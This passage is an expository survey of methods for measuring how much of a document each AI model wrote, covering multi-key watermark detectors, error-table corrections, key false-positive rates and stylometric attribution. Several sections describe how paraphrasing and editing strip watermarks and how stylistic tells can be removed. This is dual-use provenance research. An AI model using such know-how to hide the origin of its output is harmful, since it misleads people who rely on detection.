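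For the main test, the researchers assembled 42 documents of about 400 tokens from text that OPT-1.3B generated at a temperature of 1. Each document alternated five unmarked passages of 40 tokens with four watermarked passages of 50 tokens, each marked with a different key. The researchers replaced 20 percent of the watermarked tokens with random ones and gave the detector up to 32 candidate keys, of which only those four were in use. The table shows the fraction of surviving marks that each method assigned to the right key, with 32 candidates and a nominal false-positive rate of 5 percent.

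| Method | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|
| Highest score, with the stricter threshold | 14.7% |
| Favouring the key with the most high scores within five tokens | 25.0% |
| The team's earlier detector, which doesn't model unmarked passages | 31.5% |
| BLADE | 37.6% |
| A single-key test that knows which key was in use | 44.6% |

BLADE gave the wrong key to only 1.2 percent of the surviving marks. Increasing the number of candidate keys from four to 32 lowered its success rate by 4.7 points. Without replacements, its success rate was 44.3 percent, almost the same as that of the test that was given the key, because more neighbouring marks were intact. Temperature affected the success rate much more than the number of keys did. In a smaller test on eight documents, BLADE labelled 19 percent of surviving marks correctly at a temperature of 0.8 and 60 percent at 1.2.

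The percentages refer to surviving marks, which are far fewer than the tokens the models wrote. In these tests, the software hashed the preceding five tokens, so a mark survived only if its token and those five were all unchanged. The first five tokens of each passage also lost their marks when the researchers joined the passages. These rules imply that only about 47 of the 200 watermarked tokens kept their marks, and that BLADE labelled about 18 of those correctly. A false-positive rate of 5 percent on the remaining tokens, roughly 353, adds about 18 wrong labels. Counting labels would therefore give the watermarked passages a share of about 9 percent, although they made up 50 percent of the document.

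The probabilities BLADE calculates before labeling each token seem better suited to measuring shares than the labels themselves. They give the chance that the token lies in a passage marked with each key or in an unmarked passage. Averaging them over the document would estimate each source's share, and the estimate would also count tokens whose own marks are weak or lost. Nobody seems to have tested this, and its accuracy would depend on how well BLADE's assumptions about switching between sources fit the document.

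The tests also covered only one provider with several keys. All the passages in a document came from the same model, so one sample of token probabilities worked for every key. The researchers tried three other models, but never mixed two in one document. To divide a text among different companies' models, the verifier would need every company's key and a separate sample for each model. The optimal rule allows for differences between models, but the tested version of BLADE does not.

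### From label counts to shares

The earlier correction for a single-key test, which used the rates at which the test flags marked and unmarked tokens, extends to several keys. Other fields use the same correction to estimate how common something is, such as a disease, with an imperfect classifier. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) describes it for two classes. With more classes, the error rates form a table, often called a confusion matrix.

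Suppose a detector assigns each token to A, to B or to neither, with these made-up error rates:

| Label | Tokens from A | Tokens from B | Unmarked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 2% | 2.5% |
| B | 2% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Neither | 56% | 68% | 95% |

If A wrote 40 percent of a document and B wrote 30 percent, the detector would label 18.15 percent of the tokens as A, 10.55 percent as B and 71.3 percent as neither. To recover the shares a and b, the verifier replaces the unmarked share with 1 − a − b and solves two equations:

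0.395a − 0.005b = 0.1565

−0.005a + 0.275b = 0.0805

The right-hand sides are the fractions labelled A and B, minus the 2.5 percent of tokens that would receive each label in unmarked text. The solution is a = 0.4 and b = 0.3. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes this method for any number of classes. In matrix form, multiplying the inverse of the error table by the fractions of tokens with each label gives the shares.

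These equations have the same form as the ecologists' mixing equations. The fraction of tokens with each label is a tracer, and each source's column of error rates is its signature. The three fractions add up to one, so they provide only two independent tracers, which can separate at most three sources.

*Inequalities for Optimization of Classification Algorithms* (2025) states that the table must be invertible. Since each column adds up to 100 percent, this is the same as the uniqueness condition for the mixing equations. Suppose A and B share a key, and the detector labels 42 percent of A's tokens, 22.25 percent of B's and 2.5 percent of unmarked tokens as A, and never uses the label B. B's column is then exactly halfway between the other two, so the table has no inverse, no matter how accurately the verifier has measured the error rates.

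If the columns are similar but not identical, the table has an inverse, but sampling errors become large. The correction can also give shares below zero or above one. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* lists remedies such as clipping and rescaling the results, or replacing the equations with an optimization that allows only valid shares.

The verifier has to measure the error rates on reference text that is as predictable as the document, for the same reason as when watermark strength is unknown. If the detector considers neighbouring tokens, as BLADE does, the reference text should probably also match the document in passage length and amount of editing. Error rates measured on unedited 500-token passages would be too low for edited 50-token passages, which would make the corrected shares too low as well.

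### When one key has the wrong false-positive rate

All these methods assume that the verifier knows how unmarked text scores under each key. The usual theory describes a key chosen at random, but a company chooses one key and applies it to everything. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what difference this makes in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* They drew 1,000 keys for each of several watermarks, set the detectors to a nominal false-positive rate of 1 percent, and ran them on the first 1,000 tokens of 10,000 unmarked texts from each of 11 test collections.

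For green lists on ordinary web text, the rate averaged 0.89 percent over all the keys, but it was above 1.5 percent for 9.6 percent of them. The green list in this test depended only on the preceding token, and a few tokens, such as "the", precede a large part of all English text. A key that happens to make many common words green after "the" therefore raises the green rate of almost every document. If three companies chose their keys independently, the chance that at least one key had a rate above 1.5 percent would be 26 percent. With 32 keys, it would be 96 percent.

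Hashing more of the preceding text largely solves this for ordinary prose. In a simplified green-list detector, hashing four preceding tokens instead of one reduced the proportion of bad keys on web text from 11.8 percent to zero. On computer code, which repeats longer phrases, 1.6 percent of keys were still bad.

This may explain why two results on TextSeal appear to conflict. Sander and colleagues checked their detector on a million Wikipedia passages and found that its false-positive rate never exceeded the nominal one. Dao and colleagues found that 9.4 percent of TextSeal keys had false-positive rates above 1.5 percent on Wikipedia. Sander and colleagues generally hashed three preceding tokens, while Dao and colleagues hashed one. BLADE's tests hashed five, and its false-positive rate on human-written text stayed close to the nominal 5 percent.

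SynthID-Text has two kinds of detector. One averages the scores and compares that average with its theoretical distribution. With this detector, no keys were bad on web text and 3.8 percent were bad on code. The other, called Bayesian, is a trained classifier with no theoretical distribution, so Dao and colleagues set its threshold for each key using 10,000 unmarked web texts. It worked on similar web text, but on Python code it wrongly flagged an average of 34 percent of texts, and every key was bad. Dao and colleagues suspect that the deployed watermarks rely on a version of the Bayesian detector, but they could not confirm it. The averaging detector looks safer for measuring shares.

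For detectors with a theoretical distribution, Dao and colleagues recommend a much stricter threshold. To keep the overall false-alarm rate to 1 percent, the verifier runs the test at a nominal rate of 0.0025 percent. If the false-alarm rate averages at most 0.0025 percent over all keys, then at most one key in 200 (0.5 percent) can have a rate above 0.5 percent. The chance of drawing one of those keys and the chance of a false alarm with any other key then total at most 1 percent.

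With this threshold, no tested key had a rate above 1.5 percent on any collection. Detection of watermarked texts of 1,000 tokens fell only from 99.8 to 99.3 percent for green lists, and from 97.8 to 93.4 percent for SynthID-Text's averaging detector. Detection fell more for shorter passages, which matters for a verifier looking for a 50-token passage.

A stricter threshold protects against false accusations but doesn't correct a share. If a key makes 51 percent of unmarked tokens green instead of 50, a model that wrote nothing will get a share of 4 percent, regardless of the document's length. Typical shifts are probably smaller. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the number of bad green-list keys on web text suggests a typical shift of about a quarter of a percentage point, which would change a share by about 1 point. That is small compared with the standard error of 6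 points for a 1,000-token document, but larger than the standard error of 0.6 points for a collection of 100,000 tokens. The verifier could reduce this error by measuring each key's average on unmarked text of the same kind instead of assuming the theoretical value.

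## What if one model rewrites another model's text?

The mixing equations treat a document as passages joined end to end, where each token has one source and scores as marked only under that source's key. Editing breaks this assumption. When someone asks model B to improve model A's draft, B generates a new text, but the draft is part of B's prompt and influences every word. B may copy one sentence exactly and completely reword the next.

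### Three meanings of a share

Suppose model A drafts a 1,000-token report and model B paraphrases it. The new version also has 1,000 tokens, and 500 of them match the draft. We could say that A's share is 50 percent, because half the tokens come from its draft. We could also say that B's share is 100 percent, because B generated the whole text and could have chosen other words. Or we could say that A's share is 100 percent, because every fact and argument comes from the draft. Each answer is reasonable for some purpose, but the first two shares add up to 150 percent.

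A watermark doesn't measure any of these exactly. A's key responds only to tokens that survive along with the preceding tokens that the software hashed, and B's key responds only where B had a real choice. If the user asked B only to correct the grammar, B will almost certainly copy the next word of the draft, so that word carries no signal under B's key. By contrast, Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries its watermark, because Claude chose every word.

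The equations therefore still work fairly well for a lightly edited text, in which most copied tokens score as A's and the corrections as B's. They become less accurate as B rewrites more. After a full translation, A's token watermark is gone, and the equations would give A a share of zero even if all the ideas were A's. B's share would be close to the fraction of tokens B chose, if the verifier knew how strong B's watermark is in translations.

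### How editing destroys scores

If the software hashes the five preceding tokens, as in BLADE's tests, a token's score survives only if that token and the five before it are unchanged. When an editor replaces 20 percent of the tokens at random, the chance of this is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent.

A wrote 400 tokens of the earlier 1,000-token document. If an editor replaces 80 of them, the remaining 320 make up 32 percent of the document. The table shows the verifier's average estimate of A's share, calculated from the rule above and ignoring the few tokens at the start of A's passage.

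| Preceding tokens hashed | Replaced tokens scattered at random | Replaced tokens in one block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.6% | 31.9% |
| 4 | 13.1% | 31.6% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 31.5% |

The missing share appears as unmarked text, and a longer document wouldn't correct the error. The error depends as much on where the edits fall as on how many there are. Hashing only one token would preserve more scores, but in Dao and colleagues' tests it also made keys with the wrong false-positive rate more common.

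The 2025 study by Li and colleagues defines a model's share as a fraction of scores, not of tokens, because this is simpler and nearly all detectors work with scores. They tested their estimators on fully watermarked Gumbel-max text after random edits. For text from OPT-1.3B at a temperature of 1, the weighted estimator's average error was 0.1 percentage points after substitutions, 0.8 after insertions and 6.6 after deletions. The simple count of low scores did better after deletions, with an error of 3.8 points. These errors are measured against the share of scores that survive the edits, so an estimator this accurate could still give an estimate of 26 percent for a text in which 80 percent of the model's tokens survive.

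Even light editing can make a weak watermark harder to detect. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, replaced 5 percent of the tokens in 400-token texts with synonyms. This lowered the detection rate of the usual Gumbel-max test from 87.8 percent to 64.7 percent, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The watermark was already weak because the researchers had generated the texts at a temperature of 0.3.

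They also prove that adding up scores is not the best way to detect a watermark after heavy editing. Their alternative compares the distribution of scores with the one expected from unmarked text and finds the range where the two differ most. Suppose that, in a text of n tokens, the fraction of surviving marks shrinks like n^(−p), and the total probability of all tokens except the most likely one shrinks like n^(−q). In long texts, the new test succeeds if q + 2p < 1, while tests that add up scores need q + p < 1/2.

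If q is 0.2 and we ignore constant factors, adding up scores in a 10,000-token text would require about 6 percent of the marks to survive, but the new test would require only about 2.5 percent. A verifier might therefore be able to show that A contributed to a heavily edited text but not measure how much.

### Two watermarks in one text

If the editor also adds a watermark, the finished text may contain both B's watermark and remnants of A's. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this a watermark collision in *Lost in Overlap*. In their main experiment, LLaMA-2-13B wrote watermarked continuations of web texts, up to 128 tokens long, then paraphrased them with a different watermark or none. They tested for each watermark separately, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The table shows their results when both watermarks used green lists, with different keys. The first watermark had a δ of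 2, and the second had a δ of either 2 (weak) or 5 (strong).

| Paraphraser | Texts with first watermark detected | Texts with second watermark detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | – |
| No watermark | 71.7% | – |
| Weak watermark | 52.8% | 19.8% |
| Strong watermark | 4.1% | 97.4% |

The detectors often missed both watermarks when the paraphraser's was weak, and found almost only the paraphraser's when it was strong. Watermarks competed similarly in the other schemes that Luo and colleagues tested, though the balance between them varied. After the text was translated into French and back, the first green list was still detectable in 44.8 percent of texts when the translator had no watermark and in 28.5 percent when it had a strong one.

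A strong watermark probably makes the paraphraser replace more of A's words, which may be why Luo and colleagues conclude that overlapping watermarks compete. The watermarks may not interfere directly, since with independent green lists, a word on B's list is as likely as any other to be on A's. The texts' perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts them, supports this explanation. It averaged 7.0 after unmarked paraphrasing, 8.6 with the weak watermark and 15.7 with the strong one. In another test, a smaller model filled in masked words but left the rest of the text unchanged, and the first watermark's average z-score fell only from 4.1 to between 3.4 and 3.9. Researchers would have to compare paraphrases that changed the same number of words to separate the effect of interference from the effect of more rewriting.

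The 19.8 percent in the table is also hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues suggest that an existing watermark makes it harder to add a weak one, but they compare this figure with the 99.9 percent for text the model wrote freely. A paraphraser has to keep the original meaning, so it has fewer choices and would probably leave a weaker watermark even in a text that had none. If so, a verifier who measured the strength of B's watermark on freely written text would underestimate B's share of a paraphrase.

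### Newer tests of rewriting

No one seems to have repeated this experiment with separate keys and the watermarks that companies use today. More recent tests separately support its two main findings, that the first watermark fades and that the rewriter's own watermark can be strong.

*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their components. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct paraphrased the watermarked texts, the detector flagged 34.9 percent of those from one model and 57.0 percent of those from another. It flagged at most 1.1 percent of paraphrased texts that had never been watermarked. The paraphrases kept most of the original meaning, even though many lost the watermark. On a similarity scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical texts score 1, they scored 0.63 against the originals, while two answers by the model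 to the same prompt scored 0.13 against each other.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports a larger loss for SynthID. After paraphrasing, the detector no longer found the watermark in 58 of the 59 texts where it had found one. It also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased texts that had never been watermarked. These figures may not be typical, because the study's detection rate for green-list texts was only 30 percent before any paraphrasing, far lower than other researchers have found.

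Wang and Li tested whether a rewriter can leave a new watermark. Three models each used ByteMark while rewriting text from a fourth. The detector could distinguish all three models' output from human writing. But all the models shared one key, so the test couldn't measure how much of the original watermark remained.

*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes using this effect deliberately to watermark an existing text. A model paraphrases the text one sentence or paragraph at a time with the watermark switched on. If a person wrote the original, the result carries the watermark of a model that contributed only the wording.

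Images can often carry two watermarks at once. When *Signpost Watermarking* (2026) tested one image watermark on top of another, most pairs remained readable, and two of the underlying watermarks kept at least 99 percent of their bits no matter which watermark was added over them. An image watermark can make small changes to pixels that already carry another, but a paraphraser replaces whole words and removes A's scores along with them.

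Some newer text watermarks might coexist better because they mark whole sentences according to their meaning. *SAMark* (2026) and *AliMark* (2026) present such watermarks, designed to survive paraphrasing. AliMark's detector also tries merging and splitting sentences, in case the paraphraser changed the sentence boundaries.

If A used such a watermark and B used one that marks tokens, the verifier might measure a share close to 100 percent with each key for the same paraphrase. The shares would no longer add up to 100 percent, so the mixing equations wouldn't apply. But the verifier would learn that the content of the sentences came from A and the wording from B, which the equations couldn't show. This is a deduction from how the two kinds of watermark work, and nobody seems to have tested it.

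### Writing or editing?

Anthropic says in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that its watermark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this." It adds that people often use Claude to proofread, translate or summarize, so the ideas, text or data may come from elsewhere. If a verifier calculates a share of 40 percent under Claude's key, Claude may have written 40 percent of the document, reworded 40 percent of someone else's, or revised a whole document less thoroughly.

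There is also no obvious point at which a model stops editing a text and starts writing it. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) had a model edit human peer reviews at four levels, from minimum to maximum, and compared each result with the original using a similarity measure in which identical texts score 1. The average score fell from 0.98 at the minimum level to 0.93, 0.86 and then 0.68 at the maximum.

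Evidence other than watermarks may help to distinguish text a model wrote from text it edited. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that AI-generated text has a more varied vocabulary and higher entropy than human text. When models edited human text, its vocabulary became only slightly more varied and its entropy fell, so editing did not make it resemble AI-generated text.

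*MixDetect* (2026) introduces a detector that scores the extent of AI editing word by word, without a key. In a test on 86 sets of essays, the AI-edited version always scored higher than both the first human draft and the human revision. When people edited AI-generated text, the score fell by 0.31 in the passages they had changed and by 0.11 elsewhere. The score also rises when a model edits text that was already AI-generated, but it measures AI editing in general, not each model's share of it.

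### Measuring contributions to the content

People disagree about whether the original writer or the paraphraser counts as the author. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) sets out arguments for both. It supports the paraphraser with the theory that a text becomes independent of its author once it exists, so whoever transforms it can be considered the author of the new version. It supports the original writer with the legal distinction between ideas and their expression, but that distinction seems to favour the paraphraser, because it ties authorship to expression, which a paraphrase changes. The paper concludes that the answer depends on the use.

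Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a measure that credits the original writer for content that survives rewording. They start from the information in a text y, which is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model would produce the text without any input. The less likely the text, the more information it contains. The human contribution is the fraction of this information that the person's input x accounts for:

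φ = (I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y)

where I(y) is the information in the text and I(y|x) is what remains once the model has the input. If a text contains 1,000 bits of information without the input and 300 bits with it, the person contributed 70 percent.

Xie and colleagues tested this on news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. As expected, the measure was highest when a model polished a complete human text, lower when the model wrote from a summary, and lowest when it had only a title. They also asked people which example in each of 1,500 pairs involved more human contribution. The measure matched 96 percent of the judgments, although the researchers had included only pairs whose values differed by more than 0.1.

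The same formula could measure model A's contribution to a text that model B rewrote, with A's draft as the input. But the verifier would need the draft and B's probabilities, and usually has neither. Xie and colleagues also give a version that needs only the finished text and estimates the least that a person must have contributed. That version couldn't show whether the contribution came from a person or from another model. The amount of information also doesn't measure importance, since a long list of unusual names could contain more information than an essay's main idea.

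### Could a correction recover the original share?

Isotope ratios shift inside the body, and ecologists correct for this with offsets measured in feeding experiments. A verifier could try something similar by having B edit samples of A's writing and measuring what fraction of A's scores remains. If 26 percent remains, dividing the estimate of 10.5 percent by 0.26 gives A's original share, about 40 percent.

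But an animal's body treats similar meals in roughly the same way, whereas B's changes depend on what the user asks for. The fraction of the scores that survives may range from nearly all, if the user asks B to fix the punctuation, to almost none, if the user asks it to start again in a different tone. The verifier rarely knows which request the user made. Even if 0.26 is the right correction, dividing by it magnifies the random error. For the 1,000-token document, the standard error of A's share would rise from about 6 percentage points to 24.

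A watermark with two parts might let the verifier measure the damage in the document itself. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) describes Cocktail, a scheme that divides the rounds of a tournament between a robust signal meant to survive editing and a fragile one that reveals editing. The detector uses both signals to tell whether a text is intact, altered or unmarked.

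The same idea could in principle correct a share. Suppose that A's text carries two signals, one that hashes one preceding token and another that hashes five. After the scattered edits in the table, the signals would give A shares of 25.6 and 10.5 percent. The second share is 41 percent of the first, so each of the four extra preceding tokens multiplies the share by about 0.8. Dividing 25.6 by 0.8 gives the share expected from a signal that hashes no preceding tokens. The result is 32 percent, which is exactly A's share of surviving tokens. If the replaced tokens formed one block, the two signals would give 31.9 and 31.5 percent, and the same calculation would again give 32 percent.

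This calculation is untested, and it would need a lot of text. If both signals were as strong as the green list in the earlier examples, the standard error would be about 1 percentage point at 100,000 tokens and about 10 points at 1,000. The calculation also recovers only the tokens that survived, so the verifier couldn't tell whether the 80 replacement tokens stand where A's words used to be or in a passage that A never wrote.

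## Can writing style identify models without watermarks?

In the 1,000-token example, 200 tokens carried no watermark. Model D wrote 120 of them and a person wrote the other 80, and no number of keys can separate the two. But D probably favours different words from the person. If a verifier knows how often each source uses certain words, it can use those frequencies as tracers in the same mixing equations.

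Suppose the verifier lists words that AI models use more often than people do, and counts how many of the document's tokens are on the list. In reference text, with made-up rates, these words account for 30 percent of A's tokens, 28 percent of B's, 29 percent of C's, 32 percent of D's and 20 percent of the person's. The document's expected rate is the average of these, weighted by the shares, or 28.74 percent. The verifier already knows from the watermarks that A, B and C wrote 40, 30 and 10 percent of the document, so they contribute 23.3 points of that rate. D and the person wrote the remaining 20 percent and must contribute the other 5.44 points, which is possible only if D wrote 12 percent of the document and the person wrote 8 percent. The three watermarks and the word list give the verifier four tracers, the minimum needed to measure the shares of five sources.

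Even if the reference rates were exactly right, the estimate of D's share would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points in a document of 1,000 tokens. The error would fall to 1.4 points in a collection of 100,000 tokens.

With word frequencies, an error about one source can also distort the estimated shares of the others, which doesn't happen with separate keys. Under A's key, only A's text differs from the baseline, but every source has its own rate for every word. If A's user asked for a livelier style that raised A's rate from 30 to 32 percent, the verifier's estimate of A's share wouldn't change, but the verifier would put D's share at about 19 percent instead of 12 and the person's at 1 percent instead of 8.

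### How many tracers do words provide?

A verifier can count thousands of words, phrases and punctuation marks, but a feature adds a tracer only if it separates the sources in a new way. These made-up rates, per 10,000 tokens, show how three words can amount to one tracer:

| Source | "notably" | "furthermore" | "crucial" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Model Y | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Person | 2 | 2 | 2 |

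Y uses every counted word at a rate halfway between X's and the person's, so a text by Y has the same word rates as an equal mix of text by X and the person. Counting a hundred more words with the same pattern wouldn't help. The verifier needs a word that Y uses more or less often than that mix does.

Some words can separate two generations of models from each other as well as from people. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) found that "together" became rarer in the abstracts of arXiv preprints and then rapidly more common, probably because older models use it less often than people do and newer ones use it more often.

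A classifier's labels for texts or passages can also serve as tracers. As with watermark labels, the verifier can use a table of error rates to convert the fraction of texts or passages with each label into each model's share.

### The cost of similar signatures

Two signatures can satisfy the uniqueness condition and still be so similar that measuring the models' shares requires a very long text. Suppose a marker word makes up 2.0 percent of one model's tokens and 1.8 percent of another's. In a text that is half from each, the count of that word has a standard deviation of about 0.137 per token, while the models' rates differ by only 0.002. To measure each model's share with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the verifier needs (0.137 / (0.002 × 0.05))² tokens, or about 1.9 million.

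The table applies the same calculation to other kinds of evidence, again for an equal mix of two sources and a standard error of 5 points.

| Evidence | Rate in first source | Rate in second source | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common word | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1,900,000 |
| One rare word | 0.20% | 0.02% | 136,000 |
| 24 common words, half favoured by each model | 2.0% or 1.8% | 1.8% or 2.0% | 79,000 |
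| Green-list watermark | 75% | 50% | 1,400 |

Estimating the models' shares from a rare word takes a lot of text, even if one model uses the word ten times as often as the other. Combining words helps more, but the 24 words in the table would have to make up nearly half of all the text. These figures treat each token as an independent draw. In practice, a writer who uses a word once is likely to use it again, so the true requirements would be higher.

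### Naming the model behind a whole text

Real models differ in many more ways than one word. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected responses to the same set of prompts from five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each model. On new responses, it identified the right model 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Accuracy levelled off once the classifier was given about 256 tokens of a response.

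To find out where the fingerprint lies, the researchers repeated the experiment with altered responses:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full responses | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Most of the fingerprint survives when the words are shuffled. This helps with measuring shares, because word counts from different passages can be added together. A pattern that depends on the structure of a whole response might disappear when someone pastes part of it elsewhere.

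More recent classifiers need no training on the candidate models. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models which model had written each of a set of stories, news articles and opinion pieces. The texts came from 34 models made by 11 companies, and the detecting models had no list of candidates and no web access. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 percent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so for 99.8 percent. For texts from the other eight companies, Opus was right only 20 percent of the time and Fable 35 percent.

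The detectors also explained their answers, associating GPT with hedged claims and a missing comma before "and" in lists, Claude with dry wit and spaces around dashes, and Gemini with clichés and invented quotations. Some of these habits, such as the missing comma, are easy to count and so might make useful tracers, but an editor can easily remove them.

In a separate test of whether a person or a model had written a text, the prompt also asked for AI's share of the prose, from 0 to 1. Desai and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was on the right side of 0.5, so their accuracy figures don't show how well the detectors measure a share.

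An investigator with thousands of complete posts could label each one and correct the totals for the classifier's errors. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev warn in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* that proportions found by counting labels can become more biased even as the percentage of correctly classified documents rises. This can happen if the remaining errors mostly go in one direction, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

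### Measuring AI text in a collection

A verifier can also skip the labels and estimate the total directly from word frequencies. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, did this for peer reviews at conferences on AI. They treated the reviews as a mixture:

(1 − α)P + αQ

where P is the distribution of human-written sentences, Q is that of AI-written sentences, and α is the AI share. They estimated P from reviews written before ChatGPT. For Q, they gave ChatGPT the papers and the review instructions and had it write reviews of its own.

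Their method uses only adjectives. For each sentence, it calculates how probable its combination of adjectives would be under P and under Q, and then finds the α that makes the whole collection most probable, without labeling any individual sentence. The researchers tested the method on mixtures of human and AI reviews with known shares from 0 to 25 percent, and its errors stayed below 2.4 percentage points. The best method that classified individual texts had errors of up to 11.2 points.

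For the conferences after ChatGPT's release, the estimates ranged from 6.5 to 16.9 percent of the review text. "Meticulous" became almost 35 times as common in one conference's reviews. Proofreading by ChatGPT raised the estimate only slightly, so the method seems to measure substantial rewriting.

Estimates of this kind depend on how researchers produce their AI reference text. Two other studies applied the same general approach to the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 and estimated 35 and 18 percent. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, attribute the difference to the choice of models and prompts.

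Their own method avoids AI reference text. They counted the papers that contained a given marker word and extended the trend from 2018–2022 to predict how many would have contained it without AI. In December 2025, for example, 50 percent of biomedical abstracts contained "these", compared with a predicted 33 percent. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, AI must have affected at least this fraction of them:

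(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 25 percent

With a larger set of marker words, nearly every AI-assisted paper should contain at least one, so the minimum estimate comes close to the true share. For full papers in December 2025, the estimate was 89 percent.

The 89 percent estimate is the share of papers in which AI had any noticeable influence, not the share of text that AI wrote. A paper with one AI-polished paragraph counts as much as one drafted entirely by AI. In random samples of 255 words, the estimate was 68 percent for discussion sections and 32 percent for methods sections. These are also fractions of samples with signs of AI, not fractions of tokens.

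### Several models at once

These studies treat all AI text as one source. Geng and colleagues seem to have published the only estimate of several models' shares together. They had 11 versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude rewrite 2,000 preprint abstracts from 2022, using a short prompt and a long one, and recorded how each combination changed the frequency of each word. They then fitted this equation to the abstracts that people actually submitted:

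r = η₀ + Σₘ ηₘ fₘ/f₀

where r is a word's observed frequency divided by its predicted frequency without AI, η₀ is the human share, ηₘ is the share from model and prompt m, and fₘ/f₀ is the word's frequency in that model's rewrites divided by its frequency in the originals. This is the ecologists' mixing equation with both sides divided by the human frequency. The fit keeps every share between 0 and 1 and makes them add up to one.

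If every combination of model version and prompt counts as a source, there are 23 sources including human writing, and measuring their shares requires at least 22 independent tracers. The main calculation used 2,741 words as tracers, which is more than enough in number. It put the AI share near zero before ChatGPT's release, as expected. The estimated share of text resembling GPT-3.5 rose and then fell, which is plausible as people moved to newer models. When the researchers used 126 very common words instead, the estimates fluctuated more. They suspect that the use of these words differs too little between models.

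Geng and colleagues suggest how to build a test on mixtures with known shares but don't report running one. Such a test matters because a fit can give the right total for AI while dividing it wrongly among similar models. Their classifiers often misidentified the source of even a single abstract. With four candidates, accuracy was 69 to 79 percent for older models and 57 to 66 percent for newer ones. With seven candidates (human writing, three GPT models, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude), the best classifier recognized 49 percent of DeepSeek's abstracts and 58 percent of Claude's.

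These rates are much lower than those from Sun and colleagues or Desai and colleagues, perhaps because rewriting an existing abstract gives a model less freedom than answering a question or writing a story. A verifier could still add up the estimated shares of similar versions, as ecologists do with similar foods. A company's combined share would probably be more reliable than the share for any one of its models.

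### Models trained on other models' text

A model trained on another model's output can inherit that model's fingerprint. Sun and colleagues showed this with Llama and Gemma, two small open models from different companies. After they trained the base version of each on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. They also trained two copies of a third model, one on Llama's responses and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9 percent of the time.

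Something similar may have happened with commercial models. Desai and colleagues' three best detectors attributed at least 89 percent of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Anthropic has accused both companies of training on Claude's output. The detectors also found the same dry wit in these texts as in Claude's, and found it far less often in texts by earlier Kimi and GLM models. This makes it less likely that they just defaulted to a familiar company when given text from unfamiliar models.

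If a document contains text from both Claude and Kimi K3, style-based estimates would therefore probably attribute nearly all of it to Claude. More text would help only if the verifier had accurate, distinct signatures for the two models.

### New versions and new prompts

A signature can also go out of date. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the oldest of four versions from each of five model families and tested them on the other three. The best existing method was right 99.6 percent of the time on the versions it had seen but only 72 percent on newer ones.

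Their own method, ATLAS, does better. It adapts a small language model separately to each family's writing, then checks which adapted model assigns each token the highest probability. It limits each token's influence so that a single unusual word can't decide the result. ATLAS identified the right family for 84 percent of texts from new versions, and for 74 percent when the subject and instructions were also new.

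ATLAS scores each token for every model family, much as a watermark detector scores it for every key. The average scores over a document would serve as tracers, and the averages over text from each family would serve as signatures. This is an inference, because Ko and colleagues attribute each text to a single source and leave mixed authorship to future work.

Desai and colleagues' results suggest that a company's general style lasts longer than the signature of any one version. Opus 5.5 identified the company behind two models released after it, but never named the exact version for texts from the 24 models released in 2026. Fable 5.2 named the exact version for one text in 1,792. A verifier can probably identify a new model's company even without a signature precise enough for the mixing equations.

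An outdated error table also biases the estimated shares. Suppose a classifier chooses between two model families and was right 99 percent of the time in tests, but is right only 84 percent of the time on each family's new versions. If the first family wrote 70 percent of a collection of posts, the classifier will attribute 63.6 percent to that family. Correcting this figure with the old error rates gives 64 percent, while the new rates would give the true share of 70 percent.

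Users also change a model's style. When Sun and colleagues asked four small open models to keep their answers under 100 words, classification accuracy fell only from 96.3 to 93.0 percent. Asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4 percent. For the five chat models, accuracy was also 91.4 percent after another model paraphrased the responses, but the researchers had trained that classifier on paraphrased responses. The result shows that paraphrased responses from different models still differ from one another. It doesn't show that a verifier could identify them using signatures learned from the original text.

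### Unknown models

A verifier may not have a signature for every model. Puccetti (2026) points out in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* that anyone can adapt a model whose weights are public, so new models can appear without announcement. A missing signature distorts the other models' shares, just as omitting a food from an ecologist's estimate of an animal's diet distorts the shares of the other foods.

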